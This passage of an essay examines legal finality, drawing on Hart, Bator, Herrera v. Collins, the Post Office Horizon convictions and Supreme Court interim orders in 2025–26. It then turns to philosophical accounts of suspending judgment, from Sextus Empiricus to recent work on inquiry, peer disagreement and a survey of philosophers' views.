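Paul can go on saying that the judge got the boundary wrong, and he may be right. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how a decision can be both final and wrong by comparing a court to the scorer in a game. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. If they quarrel too often, they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, but the scorer still has to apply the same rule. A scorer who awards a goal when the ball never crossed the line has made a mistake, even though the goal counts.

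Hart contrasted this with the game of "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. The scorer in that game cannot make a mistake, but also has nothing to go by in deciding the score. Hart was answering people who held that the law is simply whatever the courts say it is. Their view may be enough for a lawyer trying to predict a ruling, but it doesn't help the judge who has to make one. He also saw a limit to finality. If the scorer in an ordinary game is wrong often enough and everyone accepts it, the players are no longer playing the game they started.

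Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court in *Brown v. Allen* (1953) that "we are infallible only because we are final". The case concerned state prisoners who wanted federal courts to re-examine their convictions. Jackson thought that if another court sat above the Supreme Court, it would reverse many of the Supreme Court's reversals. So when a higher court disagrees with a lower one, its view prevails but is not necessarily correct.

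In *Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners* (1963), the Harvard law professor Paul Bator used a similar idea to argue against reopening most convictions. Habeas corpus is the procedure by which a prisoner asks a court to decide whether his detention is lawful. Bator began by noting that a court cannot observe the past and can only follow a procedure for finding out what happened, and any procedure can fail. If the possibility of a mistake were enough to justify a second inquiry, it would also justify a third, and the inquiry would never end. Bator concluded that a later court should ask whether the first one gave the prisoner a full and fair chance to contest the case, and should stop there if it did. He added that repeated inquiries take time and talent away from other cases, and that judges will take less care if somebody else always makes the final decision.

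Bator was right that the inquiry must stop somewhere, but this does not show that it should stop after the first fair trial. A second look is worthwhile if it is likely to correct more mistakes than it introduces, which depends on whether the second court has something the first one lacked, such as a new witness or a better test. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, shared Bator's impatience with endless review but left room for a second look in *Is Innocence Irrelevant?* (1970). He thought courts should, with some exceptions, reopen a conviction only if the prisoner could make a plausible showing of innocence.

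### Convictions that came back

The Supreme Court considered a claim of innocence in *Herrera v. Collins* (1993). A Texas jury convicted Leonel Herrera in 1982 of murdering a police officer, and he then pleaded guilty to murdering a second officer, who was killed the same night. Ten years later he produced sworn statements that his brother Raul, who had died in 1984, had killed both men. Texas gave convicted people only thirty days to request a new trial based on new evidence, so Herrera went to the federal courts.

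The Supreme Court ruled against Herrera by six votes to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that federal courts hear habeas petitions to correct violations of the Constitution, not errors of fact. He also doubted that a new trial would be more accurate, because evidence gets less reliable over time, and he noted that an innocent prisoner could ask the governor for clemency. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the Constitution might forbid executing someone who made a truly persuasive showing of innocence, but it found that Herrera's statements fell far short of that standard. They were late and inconsistent, and they blamed a dead man, whereas one of the victims had identified Herrera before dying. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, wrote that executing a person who can show that he is innocent comes "perilously close to simple murder". Texas executed Herrera that May.

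Rehnquist was probably right about Herrera's evidence, since a new trial would have had less to rely on than the first. But DNA testing has undermined his general claim about the passage of time. It has cleared hundreds of American prisoners, some decades after their convictions, because laboratories learned to analyze evidence that nobody could use at the time of trial. The court has never settled whether innocence alone entitles a prisoner to relief, as it acknowledged in *McQuiggin v. Perkins* (2013).

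The British Post Office convictions give more reason to doubt first verdicts. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that sometimes showed nonexistent shortfalls. It held its sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, responsible for the shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

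Most of what kept these errors in place had little to do with finality. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it, and the sub-postmasters could not inspect the system. The Post Office, which was the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor, failed to disclose faults it knew about. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft, and it is hard to appeal after pleading guilty.

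Each conviction also seemed to confirm that Horizon could be trusted. When a jury convicted Seema Misra in 2010, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped the result would discourage other defendants from blaming the system. Hundreds of convictions rested on the same assumption that Horizon was reliable, even though they looked like separate findings. Bowkis and colleagues fear that the combined evidence for a new AI system's safety could have the same weakness.

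Finality then made the errors slow to undo. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that its expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to mention bugs he knew about. Convicted sub-postmasters needed that advice for their appeals, but their lawyers did not see it until late 2020. The breakthrough was a civil case that 555 sub-postmasters brought about their contracts. They obtained technical records, and in December 2019 the judge found that Horizon had contained errors capable of causing shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. But when a television drama made the affair a national scandal in January 2024, courts had still overturned fewer than a hundred convictions.

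Parliament then quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, without anyone examining the individual cases. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on 24 May 2024 and covered England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the Scottish Parliament soon passed its own version. Ministers accepted that this would probably clear some people who had stolen money. The Act excluded people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected, so some were worse off for having appealed early. It also left civil judgments in place, including a 2007 order that the sub-postmaster Lee Castleton repay a supposed shortfall of about 25,000 pounds and pay 321,000 pounds in costs.

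Bator could have accepted quashing these convictions, since a defendant doesn't get a fair hearing when the prosecutor withholds evidence. But his test is hard to apply before anyone knows the hearing was unfair. Somebody has to investigate first, and the side that won may be holding the evidence. A sensible rule of finality, for a court's verdict or an AI system's, would specify what justifies reopening a question and who must hand over the relevant records.

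### Deciding less

Because a judgment is hard to undo, courts often try to decide no more than they must. American federal courts turn away disputes that are not ripe, meaning those that depend on events that may never happen. In *Texas v. United States* (1998), Texas wanted a ruling that it could put outside managers in charge of failing school districts without federal approval under voting rights law. The Supreme Court unanimously declined to rule because Texas had not yet done this in any district. Under the usual test, from *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), courts consider whether the question is fit for a decision now and how much hardship waiting would cause. Turning away an unripe case is different from declaring a *non liquet*, because the parties can come back when they have a real dispute.

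Federal judges also refuse to give advisory opinions. In 1793, when Britain and France were at war, Thomas Jefferson sent the Supreme Court 29 legal questions about American neutrality for President Washington. The justices declined to answer, citing the separation of powers, and the cabinet had to work out the rules itself. Later judges added that an abstract question lacks opposing parties with a strong reason to find flaws in each other's arguments. Other courts, including the International Court of Justice and the Supreme Court of Canada, do give advisory opinions, so a legal system can work without this restriction. The American government has to act on a plan before a federal court will rule on whether the plan is lawful.

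A court can decide a case but keep its holding narrow. In *Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission* (2018), a baker had refused on religious grounds to make a wedding cake for two men. The Supreme Court ruled for the baker, seven to two, because the state commission had shown hostility to his religion when it heard the couple's complaint. The ruling left open the question many people had expected the Court to settle, which was whether a business may refuse such an order on religious grounds.

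The seven justices agreed on little beyond the result. In separate opinions, some of them disputed whether Colorado could have ruled against the baker if it had treated his religion with respect. Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. His 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* gives the example of people who agree to protect an endangered species, some because they think we owe it to nature and others because they hope the species will yield a medicine. He thinks that judges, who have little time and disagree about first principles, are often wise to stop at the result. Stopping there would leave out most of a philosopher's work, but it lets a court rule against one side without telling that side its whole outlook is mistaken.

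Justice Antonin Scalia objected in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989) that people need to know the law before they act. He added that a judge who announces a general rule today cannot so easily favour the party she prefers tomorrow. After the cake case, florists, photographers and couples still did not know what the law allowed. Five years later, in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the court ruled for a website designer on free speech grounds, but it did not make clear which other kinds of work count as speech.

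Sunstein replies in *One Case at a Time* (1999) that wide rulings are better when people have to plan and the judges know enough to make a rule that will last. When judges know too little, a wide ruling gives clear guidance that may be wrong, and later courts will apply any mistake to everyone the rule covers. This seems right, but it relies on judges to recognise when they know too little, and the people harmed by the delay have no say in it.

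### Interim orders that harden into rules

An interim order should be the narrowest ruling, because it settles only what happens until the case is over. If Paul announces that he will cut down the remaining oaks next week, Nora can ask for a preliminary injunction to stop him until the trial, since no later judgment can restore them. A higher court can suspend the injunction with a stay. Judges have to decide on both injunctions and stays before they have heard everything, so they consider who is likely to win, the harm to each side in the meantime, and the public interest.

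The Supreme Court issued a series of these orders in 2025, after lower courts blocked many of President Trump's actions. Goldsmith (2025), in *Interim Orders, the Presidency, and Judicial Supremacy*, examines eighteen from the first seven months of Trump's second term and finds that the government won the vast majority. He notes that the orders typically contain little reasoning but can still broadly affect lower courts. According to a ProPublica analysis republished on Techdirt's *emergency docket* page, the term that ended in October 2025 was the first in which the court decided more cases on this fast track than after argument in open court.

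The Supreme Court explained part of the effect of interim orders on later cases in *Trump v. Boyle* (July 2025). The President had dismissed three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, although a statute allowed dismissal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The court had upheld such protections in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and a district judge put the three back in office. The Supreme Court stayed that order in two paragraphs. The majority wrote that the case was "squarely controlled" by *Trump v. Wilcox*, a stay granted two months earlier in a case about other agencies. It said that interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits" but should inform how judges use their discretion "in like cases".

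In *Wilcox*, the majority had compared the harm from two possible errors, much as a standard of proof does, and thought it worse for a dismissed official to go on exercising the President's power than for a wrongly dismissed one to be kept from her job. That comparison applies fairly easily to a similar agency. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the court had hardly explained *Wilcox* either and was now "layering nothing on nothing". In her view, the court had all but overturned a ninety-year-old precedent without full briefing or argument.

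The dispute intensified a month later in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, which is reproduced in full as an exhibit to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025). The NIH had cancelled research grants that did not fit the administration's priorities, and a district judge had set aside the cancellations and the internal guidance behind them. Four justices wanted to suspend his whole ruling and four wanted to leave all of it in force. Justice Barrett voted to suspend the part about the grants, because those claims probably belonged in a different court, and to leave the part about the guidance in force. Her vote decided both points, so the court reached an outcome that only she favoured.

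Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets US Cut Millions in NIH Grants* reports that the government put the sum at stake at $783 million, a figure the challengers called made up. The court reasoned that the government could not recover grant money once researchers had spent it. But the researchers had argued that they could not continue their projects without the money, so a temporary order might end some projects permanently.

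Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, used the case to rebuke the district judge for not following an earlier interim order about education grants. He wrote that lower court judges may disagree with the Supreme Court but are "never free to defy" it, and that an interim decision is a precedent like any other, so even an estimate of who would probably win had to guide similar cases. McFadden and Kapoor (2026) likewise argue that emergency decisions must be more than drafts or predictions, and that lower courts therefore owe them deference. The law professor Vladeck, in *Justice Gorsuch's Attack on Lower Courts*, answered that Gorsuch would have been more convincing if he had explained more of his reasoning. A district judge quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Lower court clashes with the Supreme Court are exploding* similarly thought it unhelpful to accuse judges of defiance when the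 Supreme Court seemed to be setting its own precedents aside without much explanation.

In April 2026, the question divided the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. A district judge had barred staff of DOGE, the President's government efficiency unit, from seeing personal records held by the Social Security Administration. The Supreme Court had stayed her injunction, giving no reasons beyond the legal test and phrases such as "after review". The appeals court then reviewed the same injunction and cancelled it by nine votes to six, but the nine judges in the majority disagreed about why.

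The Supreme Court had stayed the injunction, suspending it until the appeal was over. Six judges thought the stay left them no choice in deciding the appeal. Judge Richardson reasoned that the Supreme Court could not have granted it without concluding that the government would probably win this very appeal. Three others decided on a separate ground, that a later judgment could still repair the harm. The six dissenters denied that the stay controlled the appeal. Judge Wynn accepted that the injunction had to remain suspended, but thought that an order without reasons could not reach beyond its own result. Wynn has the better argument, because suspending the injunction until the appeal was over would be odd if the suspension had already decided the appeal. Still, a judge who ignores such a strong indication of what the higher court thinks is likely to be reversed.

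After the stay, the agency also corrected what it had told the courts, and Judge King wrote that a significant portion of the original information had been false. King did not see how a prediction based on that information could bind anyone. The nine judges in the majority replied that they had to review the injunction on the evidence the district judge had at the time, and they left the new facts for her to consider.

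The judges also argued about whether to put numbers on such predictions. An earlier panel of the same court had considered a claimant who must win all five of five independent issues and has a 75 per cent chance on each. The overall chance is 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent, by the same arithmetic that caused the problem with the claim of carelessness and injury. Nine judges rejected the method. They doubted that a judge can tell a 75 per cent chance from one of 70 or 80, and the panel had not explained what to do when winning one issue affects the chance of winning another. Judge Quattlebaum replied that lawyers estimate such chances every day. The arithmetic is correct for independent issues, so the disagreement is about whether judges can estimate the chances accurately enough.

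The Supreme Court settled the dispute over dismissals on 29 June 2026. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and that it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The decision matched the hint in *Wilcox*, as might be expected from the same justices. But for thirteen months the 1935 precedent had formally remained law while the Court let the President dismiss officials who relied on it.

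Even then, the justices declined to define the limits of executive power and said nothing definite about bodies such as the Tax Court. The dissenters predicted chaos in the lower courts. On the same day, the court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom the President had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service reports that the court upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

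The dispute over the research grants may never get that far. In January 2026, according to Law360's *American Public Health Association v. National Institutes of Health*, the government told an appeals court that new guidance and a partial settlement had left nothing to decide, though the judges seemed doubtful. If a case like this ends in a settlement, the interim order will be the Supreme Court's last ruling on it, and lower courts will have to decide how far to follow an order meant to last only until the appeal ended.

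## What it is to suspend judgment, and when it is reasonable

Suspended judgment, unlike a stay, has no set end date. Philosophers disagree about what this state of mind is and how often they should be in it themselves.

### The argument on the other side

The fullest ancient account is in *Outlines of Scepticism*, a handbook of the Pyrrhonian school by Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician who probably lived around AD 200. Sextus describes scepticism as a skill, not a doctrine. The sceptic counters a claim about how things really are with an appearance or argument that seems just as convincing. A tower looks round from far away and square from close up. If somebody argues that the order of the heavens shows that providence rules the world, the sceptic points out that good people often fare badly while bad people prosper. Once the two sides seem equally strong to him, he finds that he can accept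 neither, a state Sextus calls a standstill of the intellect.

He says that calm then follows, though not by design. He compares the sceptic to the painter Apelles, who tried to paint the foam on a horse's mouth and failed so badly that he gave up and threw his sponge at the picture. The sponge left a mark that looked exactly like foam. The first sceptics likewise hoped to become calm by finding the right answers, and became calm only after they failed.

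When a sceptic meets an argument he cannot answer, Sextus advises him to remember that nobody knew this argument before its inventor was born, although it was presumably just as sound then. A good argument on the other side may also exist undiscovered, so he should not agree yet. But this advice works equally well against every argument, including the good ones. Bator objected to endless review of convictions on similar grounds.

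### How a sceptic gets through the day

Ancient critics objected that nobody could live like this. A man who steps out of the way of a cart seems to believe that the cart is there and that it would hurt him. Diogenes Laertius, who collected lives of the philosophers, repeats a story that Pyrrho ignored carts, cliffs and dogs, and survived because his friends followed him around. Diogenes also cites a later Pyrrhonist who denied it. David Hume made the same objection in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), writing that "all human life must perish" if everyone steadily followed Pyrrhonian principles.

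Sextus replies that the sceptic goes by appearances. He perceives and thinks as nature equipped him to. He eats when he is hungry, follows the laws and customs of his country, and practises whatever craft he has learned. He agrees that honey tastes sweet and suspends judgment only on whether it is sweet in itself. A doctor such as Sextus could treat a fever the way he had learned to, without a theory of its hidden cause. Favorinus's advice to Gellius to decide the loan case by an ancestral custom fits this answer.

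In another work, Sextus takes up a harder case, in which a tyrant orders the sceptic to do something unspeakable. Critics said that the sceptic must either obey or refuse, and that either choice would show which he really thought was worse. Sextus answers that the sceptic will choose as the laws and customs he grew up with incline him to. This explains how he can act, but it makes his choice depend on his upbringing. If the customs are bad, he can oppose them only with another argument, which he will not accept either.

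The historian of philosophy Myles Burnyeat pressed the objection further in *Can the Sceptic Live His Scepticism?* (1980). A sceptic who says that honey appears sweet is reporting a taste, but when he says that two arguments appear equally strong, he has no taste or sight to report, and Burnyeat could not see how this appearance differed from a belief. Michael Frede, another historian, thought that Sextus never meant to give up ordinary beliefs, only the theories of philosophers and scientists about the real nature of things. Scholars still disagree about which reading is right. Burnyeat's objection looks strong against a sceptic with no beliefs at all, but the sceptic Frede describes could clearly survive, since he can avoid a cart without a theory of perception.

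### Whether suspending is a way of inquiring

Traditionally, a person suspends judgment by considering a question and neither believing nor disbelieving an answer to it, so someone who has never thought about the question doesn't count as suspending judgment. Guilielmo's *Suspended Judgement Rebooted* traces this definition through recent philosophy.

Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, thinks this definition is too weak. Someone might consider a question for a second, get distracted by the phone, and have no belief about it, but they would hardly have suspended judgment. She also finds the usual explanation of why people suspend judgment puzzling. Poor evidence is a reason not to believe an answer, but that leaves open why anyone would do more than not believe it. She answers that people suspend judgment in order to inquire. She holds that a person is inquiring into a question if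 and only if they have suspended judgment on it.

She uses "inquiring" to mean a state of mind rather than a set of actions. A detective and a rubbish collector may pick up the same items at a crime scene, but only the detective is trying to find out who committed the crime. An inquirer has a question on their agenda and is at least slightly alert to anything that might answer it, even if they are not doing anything about it at the moment.

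Friedman's argument that every inquirer has suspended judgment starts from an odd sentence, "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won." People can know something and wonder about it at the same time. Friedman describes putting her keys in her tennis bag, forgetting, and wondering for twenty minutes where they are. She knew all along, since she later remembered and didn't have to find out again. But something has gone wrong when a person both knows and wonders, and she concludes that people ought not to inquire into what they already know. She explains this by arguing that inquiring involves suspending judgment. Knowing involves believing, and a person who both believes an answer and suspends judgment on the question is in conflict with themselves, much like someone who holds two contradictory beliefs.

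She is more tentative about the converse, that everyone who has suspended judgment is inquiring. One of her arguments is that inquiry and suspension of judgment become inappropriate together. Once you learn that Thomas Jefferson never owned a Ferrari, it makes no sense to investigate what colour it was or to suspend judgment on its colour. She also appeals to the ordinary meaning of "suspend", since officials who suspend a match rather than cancel it plan to resume it.

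The obvious objection to this second claim, that suspending judgment is a way of inquiring, is that people give up. Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, imagines Agnes, a physicist in her late seventies who has spent decades on the question of what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang. Agnes decides that science will never find out, and stops looking without having reached an answer. Friedman would reply that Agnes can still be curious. A detective who has run out of leads may go on wondering how the thief escaped, and anyone may wonder how often Henry VIII ate custard in 1512. But people can be curious about something without trying to find it out. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, points out that they can wish or hope to know something without aiming to learn it. If idle curiosity is enough for inquiry, the claim that suspending judgment is a way of inquiring becomes much less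 interesting.

People who check what they already believe are a problem for her first claim. Richard, another of Wagner's characters, believes that a film starts at eight and looks it up to be safe. A pharmacist may be sure that a dose is right and still check it because a mistake could kill someone. Friedman grants that checking can be the right thing to do overall, but holds that inquiring into what one knows is always inappropriate in some respect. It is hard to say in what respect the pharmacist has done wrong. Wagner's account seems better here. The pharmacist keeps her belief throughout but sets it aside for the check, as a judge sets aside inadmissible evidence.

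McGrath defines suspending judgment differently, as putting off judgment. Suppose you have some spots on your skin that are probably harmless, as earlier ones were, and a conclusive test result is due in a few days. You could form a belief now, but you have a good reason to wait. Under this definition, people can inquire without suspending judgment. A baseball umpire who has just seen a pitch is trying to judge at once whether it was a strike, so he isn't putting anything off. The example is less convincing on the traditional definition, because for a fraction of a second the umpire has considered the question and has no belief about it. Guilielmo defends a version of that definition. He thinks that suspending judgment is being unable to judge after looking into the matter, like a pedestrian who cannot tell whether an approaching car will stop. His version requires that looking into the matter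 cause the lack of belief, so it also deals with the person distracted by the phone.

This dispute is partly about a word, but the cases do show that not believing an answer is separate from still looking for one, and that people have different reasons for each. Whether Agnes should believe a theory of the Big Bang depends on the evidence, but whether she should keep looking also depends on how much the answer matters, how much time and effort the search takes, and how likely it is to succeed. Gellius had good reason to be undecided about the loan, but that did not settle whether he should have gone on hearing the case.

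### Being undecided and being half sure

McGrath distinguishes suspending judgment from being about 50 per cent confident. In his example, you are reading the only document that has evidence about whether a political leader ordered the torture of a prisoner, and an official will destroy it in a few minutes. The document makes it about 50 per cent likely that the leader gave the order, so you should be about half sure. But you have no reason to put off your judgment, because you will never have better evidence than you have now.

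The reverse can happen too. A juror whom the judge has told to wait for all the evidence may put the question of guilt out of her mind, so that she has no particular degree of confidence that the defendant is guilty. McGrath adds that a person could sensibly put off a judgment because someone offered her a thousand dollars to do so. The money would not make the evidence any more evenly balanced.

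In *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief* (2013), Friedman argued that a person can suspend judgment at almost any level of confidence. Imagine ten unrelated yes-or-no questions that you know nothing about, so that you are 50 per cent confident of a yes to each. Your confidence that all ten answers are yes should be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. It seems reasonable to suspend judgment on each question, and also on whether all ten answers are yes, since you have investigated the combination no more than its parts. If you instead disbelieved the combination because your confidence in it was so low, you would have formed a belief about ten subjects you know nothing about merely by joining them with "and".

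### When equally good experts disagree

Some competent philosopher has already published the case against almost any philosophical answer, so a sceptic today rarely has to supply the opposing argument, as Sextus did. Many philosophers think this disagreement is itself a reason to suspend judgment.

1. You believe that people have free will, and another philosopher believes that they do not.
2. The two of you know the same arguments and are equally intelligent, careful and honest.
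3. Before you knew the other philosopher's view, you would have said that if you ever disagreed on such a question, either of you was equally likely to be the one who was wrong.
4. You cannot now use your own argument for free will to show that the other philosopher has made the mistake, because you disagree about whether that argument works.
5. So you should think the other philosopher is as likely to be right as you are.
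6. Nobody should believe an answer that they consider no more likely to be true than its denial. You should therefore suspend judgment.

The argument is convincing in simple cases. David Christensen, who defends it, describes two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets 43 dollars and the other 45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, neither should stay confident, even if both are usually right. Suppose each gets nine bills in ten right, independently of the other. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the reverse is equally likely. So if exactly one of them is right, there is an even chance that it is either friend.

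Critics dispute the second and fourth steps. Thomas Kelly argued that the quality of the reasoning still counts after people disagree. If your argument for free will is better, the evidence supports you, even though an equally able person has failed to see it. Kelly may be right, but the philosopher with the worse argument will sincerely say the same, and neither can tell whose argument is better. Adam Elga doubted that the second step often holds outside simple cases. People who disagree about free will usually disagree about causation, blame and much else, so each may have grounds for thinking the other a poor judge of the whole area. This is probably true of many real disputes, but it also makes people easier to discount the more they disagree with you.

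### Philosophy's record

Tőzsér (2023), in *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge*, sets out a related argument that does not require anyone to decide who their equals are. Over about 2,500 years, philosophers have come to agree on some modest points, such as that a certain theory is false or that one claim follows from another, but they have produced no generally accepted answers to large questions such as whether God exists or whether we have free will. According to the argument, the best explanation of this record is that philosophical methods cannot establish such answers, and nobody can rationally believe an answer that rests only on methods like that. It follows, on this argument, that philosophers have a duty to suspend judgment on all the large questions.

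He supports the explanation with a comparison to flat-pack furniture. If one customer in five fails to assemble a cupboard, those customers probably made mistakes, but if no customer has ever succeeded, something is probably wrong with the instructions. Care and skill do not make a philosopher more likely to be right, just as a conscientious astrologer who can defend every choice behind a horoscope is no more likely to be right than a newspaper column. The argument does not apply to beliefs that nobody holds for philosophical reasons, such as the belief that other people have minds.

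One reply is that a philosopher may already have proved that we have free will, and the rest may have failed to follow the proof. In a reply to a critic in Syndicate's *Metaphilosophical Skepticism and its Discontents*, Tőzsér accepts that disagreement does not rule this out. But he thinks that other philosophers would recognise a conclusive argument, as mathematicians recognise a proof, and that we have more reason to distrust a person who claims to have one than to believe them. He seems right. Even if somebody does know the answer, this gives no particular philosopher a reason to think that they are the one who knows it.

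A better reply is that philosophy's record looks worse than it is. Bertrand Russell pointed out in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that once people can get definite knowledge of a subject, they stop calling it philosophy. Astronomy and psychology were both once part of philosophy, and the questions that remain are the ones nobody has yet found a way to settle. Carlsmith's category of conceptual research has the same feature. Russell's point weakens the claim that philosophical methods never lead to knowledge, though it doesn't show that anyone now has the answer to any of the remaining questions.

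Tőzsér himself raises a further objection through a character called Sophie, who says that nobody knows how long these problems ought to take. Philosophers might need 100,000 years to work out what it is for different things to share a property, in which case 2,500 years of failure means little. Or they might be within fifty years of the answer, and would miss it if they all gave up now. Sophie is right that the record cannot show that the search is hopeless. But she is objecting to ending the search, and philosophers could continue it while suspending judgment, which Friedman thinks is what makes a search possible.

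### An argument that applies to itself

The most familiar objection is that these arguments defeat themselves. The claim that philosophers should suspend judgment on disputed philosophical questions is a disputed philosophical claim, and its defenders reached it by philosophical methods. If they are right, they should suspend judgment on it too.

Sceptics could make an exception for their own argument. Jason Brennan, who discusses a similar argument, suggests that philosophical methods may be reliable on just the few questions that the sceptic needs. Tőzsér finds this hard to take seriously, since the only reason for the exception seems to be to save the argument. Elga made a more principled case for an exception to the argument from disagreement. He compared it to a consumer magazine that reviews everything, including other consumer magazines. The magazine cannot coherently recommend following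 both its own advice and that of a rival that disagrees with it. Elga thought that any basic rule for forming beliefs must likewise recommend itself over conflicting rules. This shows that the exception is not peculiar to sceptics, but it also lets people who follow other rules claim the same privilege.

Sextus was willing to give up his own arguments. He compared them to a purgative drug, which leaves the body along with whatever it was meant to clear out, and to a ladder that a climber kicks over after reaching the top. Wittgenstein later used the ladder to describe his own *Tractatus*. Tőzsér thinks this reply looks like an evasion, but he doesn't think the objection that the sceptic's conclusion defeats itself entitles other philosophers to keep their beliefs. Suppose a philosopher shows that the objection is right. Other experts still disagree with her about free will, and she still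 has no better explanation of why they do. She has a reason not to assert that everyone must suspend judgment, but no new reason to believe her own view.

This seems correct, and it leaves the Pyrrhonian in a stronger position than the philosopher who announces a duty to suspend judgment. A person can be unsure about free will, and also unsure whether everyone else ought to be, without contradicting themselves. Tőzsér finds that he can neither hold his philosophical beliefs with a clear conscience nor give them up. He imagines one drug that would make him certain of them and another that would make them fade. Both tempt him, but he doesn't want to become the person either would make him.

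### How many philosophers are undecided

Most philosophers do not report suspending judgment on the questions that divide them. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes a survey from autumn 2020 that asked 7,685 academic philosophers for their views on up to 100 questions, and 1,785 completed it. Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards one, write in their own view, or say that they were undecided, that the question was too unclear, or that it had no true answer.

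PhilPeople's *Free will* gives the full breakdown for that question. Only 4.55 per cent of the 1,758 respondents, or about 80 people, said they were agnostic or undecided. More than 86 per cent chose exactly one of the three listed answers. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post about the results, reports that 7 per cent were agnostic about God. For most questions, Bourget and Chalmers report one combined figure for everyone who did not choose a listed answer. The undecided are only part of that group, so the figure is an upper limit on their number.

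| Question | Accepted or leaned towards an answer | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if earlier causes determine what we do: 59.2%. Yes, and they do not: 18.8%. No: 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Does God exist? | No: 66.9%. Yes: 18.9% | 7% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes: 62.1%. No: 26.1% | At most 11.8% |
| Is the mind entirely physical? | Yes: 51.9%. No: 32.1% | At most 15.9% |
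| Do abstract objects such as numbers exist? | Yes: 38.4%. No: 41.9% | At most 19.7% |
| Is the present moment objectively special? | Yes: 27.2%. No: 38.2% | At most 36.2% |

These figures probably understate how much philosophers suspend judgment. The survey counted a person who leaned slightly towards an answer as having chosen it, although many people who lean towards an answer would not say they believe it. It also left out anyone who skipped a question or said they did not know enough about it. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited took part, and they may have been the ones who like giving their opinions. Even so, strikingly few called themselves undecided about free will when given that option.

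The survey doesn't show whether the respondents were right to take sides. They may have done so out of professional habit, since philosophers build their reputations by defending positions. Some may also be treating their answer as a working hypothesis, without really believing it.

The argument from disagreement also faces a difficulty because the sides are unequal in number. Imagine four experts who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another. If three say yes and one says no, and neither answer was likelier beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25 to 1, which makes yes about 69 per cent likely. Someone who gave every expert equal weight should then lean towards the majority rather than suspend judgment. But by this arithmetic the 1,185 atheists in the survey, against 335 theists, would make atheism practically certain.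 A head count of philosophers cannot show that much, because they learn from the same teachers and books, so their opinions are far from independent. It is also unclear whose opinions should count, since most specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists in Bourget and Chalmers's previous survey, in 2009. Bourget and Chalmers avoid inferring the truth from majority opinion, because they think it unclear whether philosophers' views tend towards the truth over time.

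### What it costs to leave a question open

A philosopher who suspends judgment avoids being wrong, but also gives critics less to criticize. Suppose a philosopher says that we have free will because we feel free when we choose. Critics can ask whether the feeling is reliable, or look for cases in which people feel free but are not. If the philosopher says only that both sides have good arguments, that may be right, but it gives critics no claim about free will to test.

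The aether theory was wrong, but it implied that the earth's motion through the aether should affect measurements of light, so Michelson and Morley had a definite effect to look for. A physicist who had merely suspended judgment on the aether would have had no prediction for them to test. Someone can produce such a prediction by stating the claim and working out what follows from it, without believing it. But people who have no view are less likely to do this.

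A question can also stay open because nobody goes back to it. Wagner notes that people can store a question as undecided, just as they store a belief, without thinking about it. The original reason may have been good, such as missing evidence, but the evidence may since have arrived. Some people also have a motive for not looking. McGrath mentions a politician who suspends judgment on climate change, perhaps without realising why, to avoid pressure to act against donors' wishes. From outside, this politician can be hard to tell from a careful person waiting for better evidence.

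One way to distinguish kinds of suspended judgment is by what would end them. Wagner describes a juror, Jane, who has heard one of four witnesses and already suspects that the defendant is guilty. She holds back because she knows that an early opinion could bias how she hears the others, and she will make up her mind when the fourth has finished. By contrast, a follower of Sextus who is waiting for an argument that nobody has thought of yet could wait indefinitely.

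Agnes takes a different risk by deciding that nobody will ever know. Wagner observes that a person can be right to be undecided and still wrong to close the inquiry. The French philosopher Auguste Comte made this mistake in 1835, when he wrote that astronomers might measure the sizes, distances and movements of the stars but would never learn their chemical composition. He had good reason to be undecided, since no one could collect a sample from a star. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen compared the dark lines in sunlight with the light that heated elements gave off in their laboratory, and found that the sun contained sodium and iron.

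## How to act on a question one has not settled

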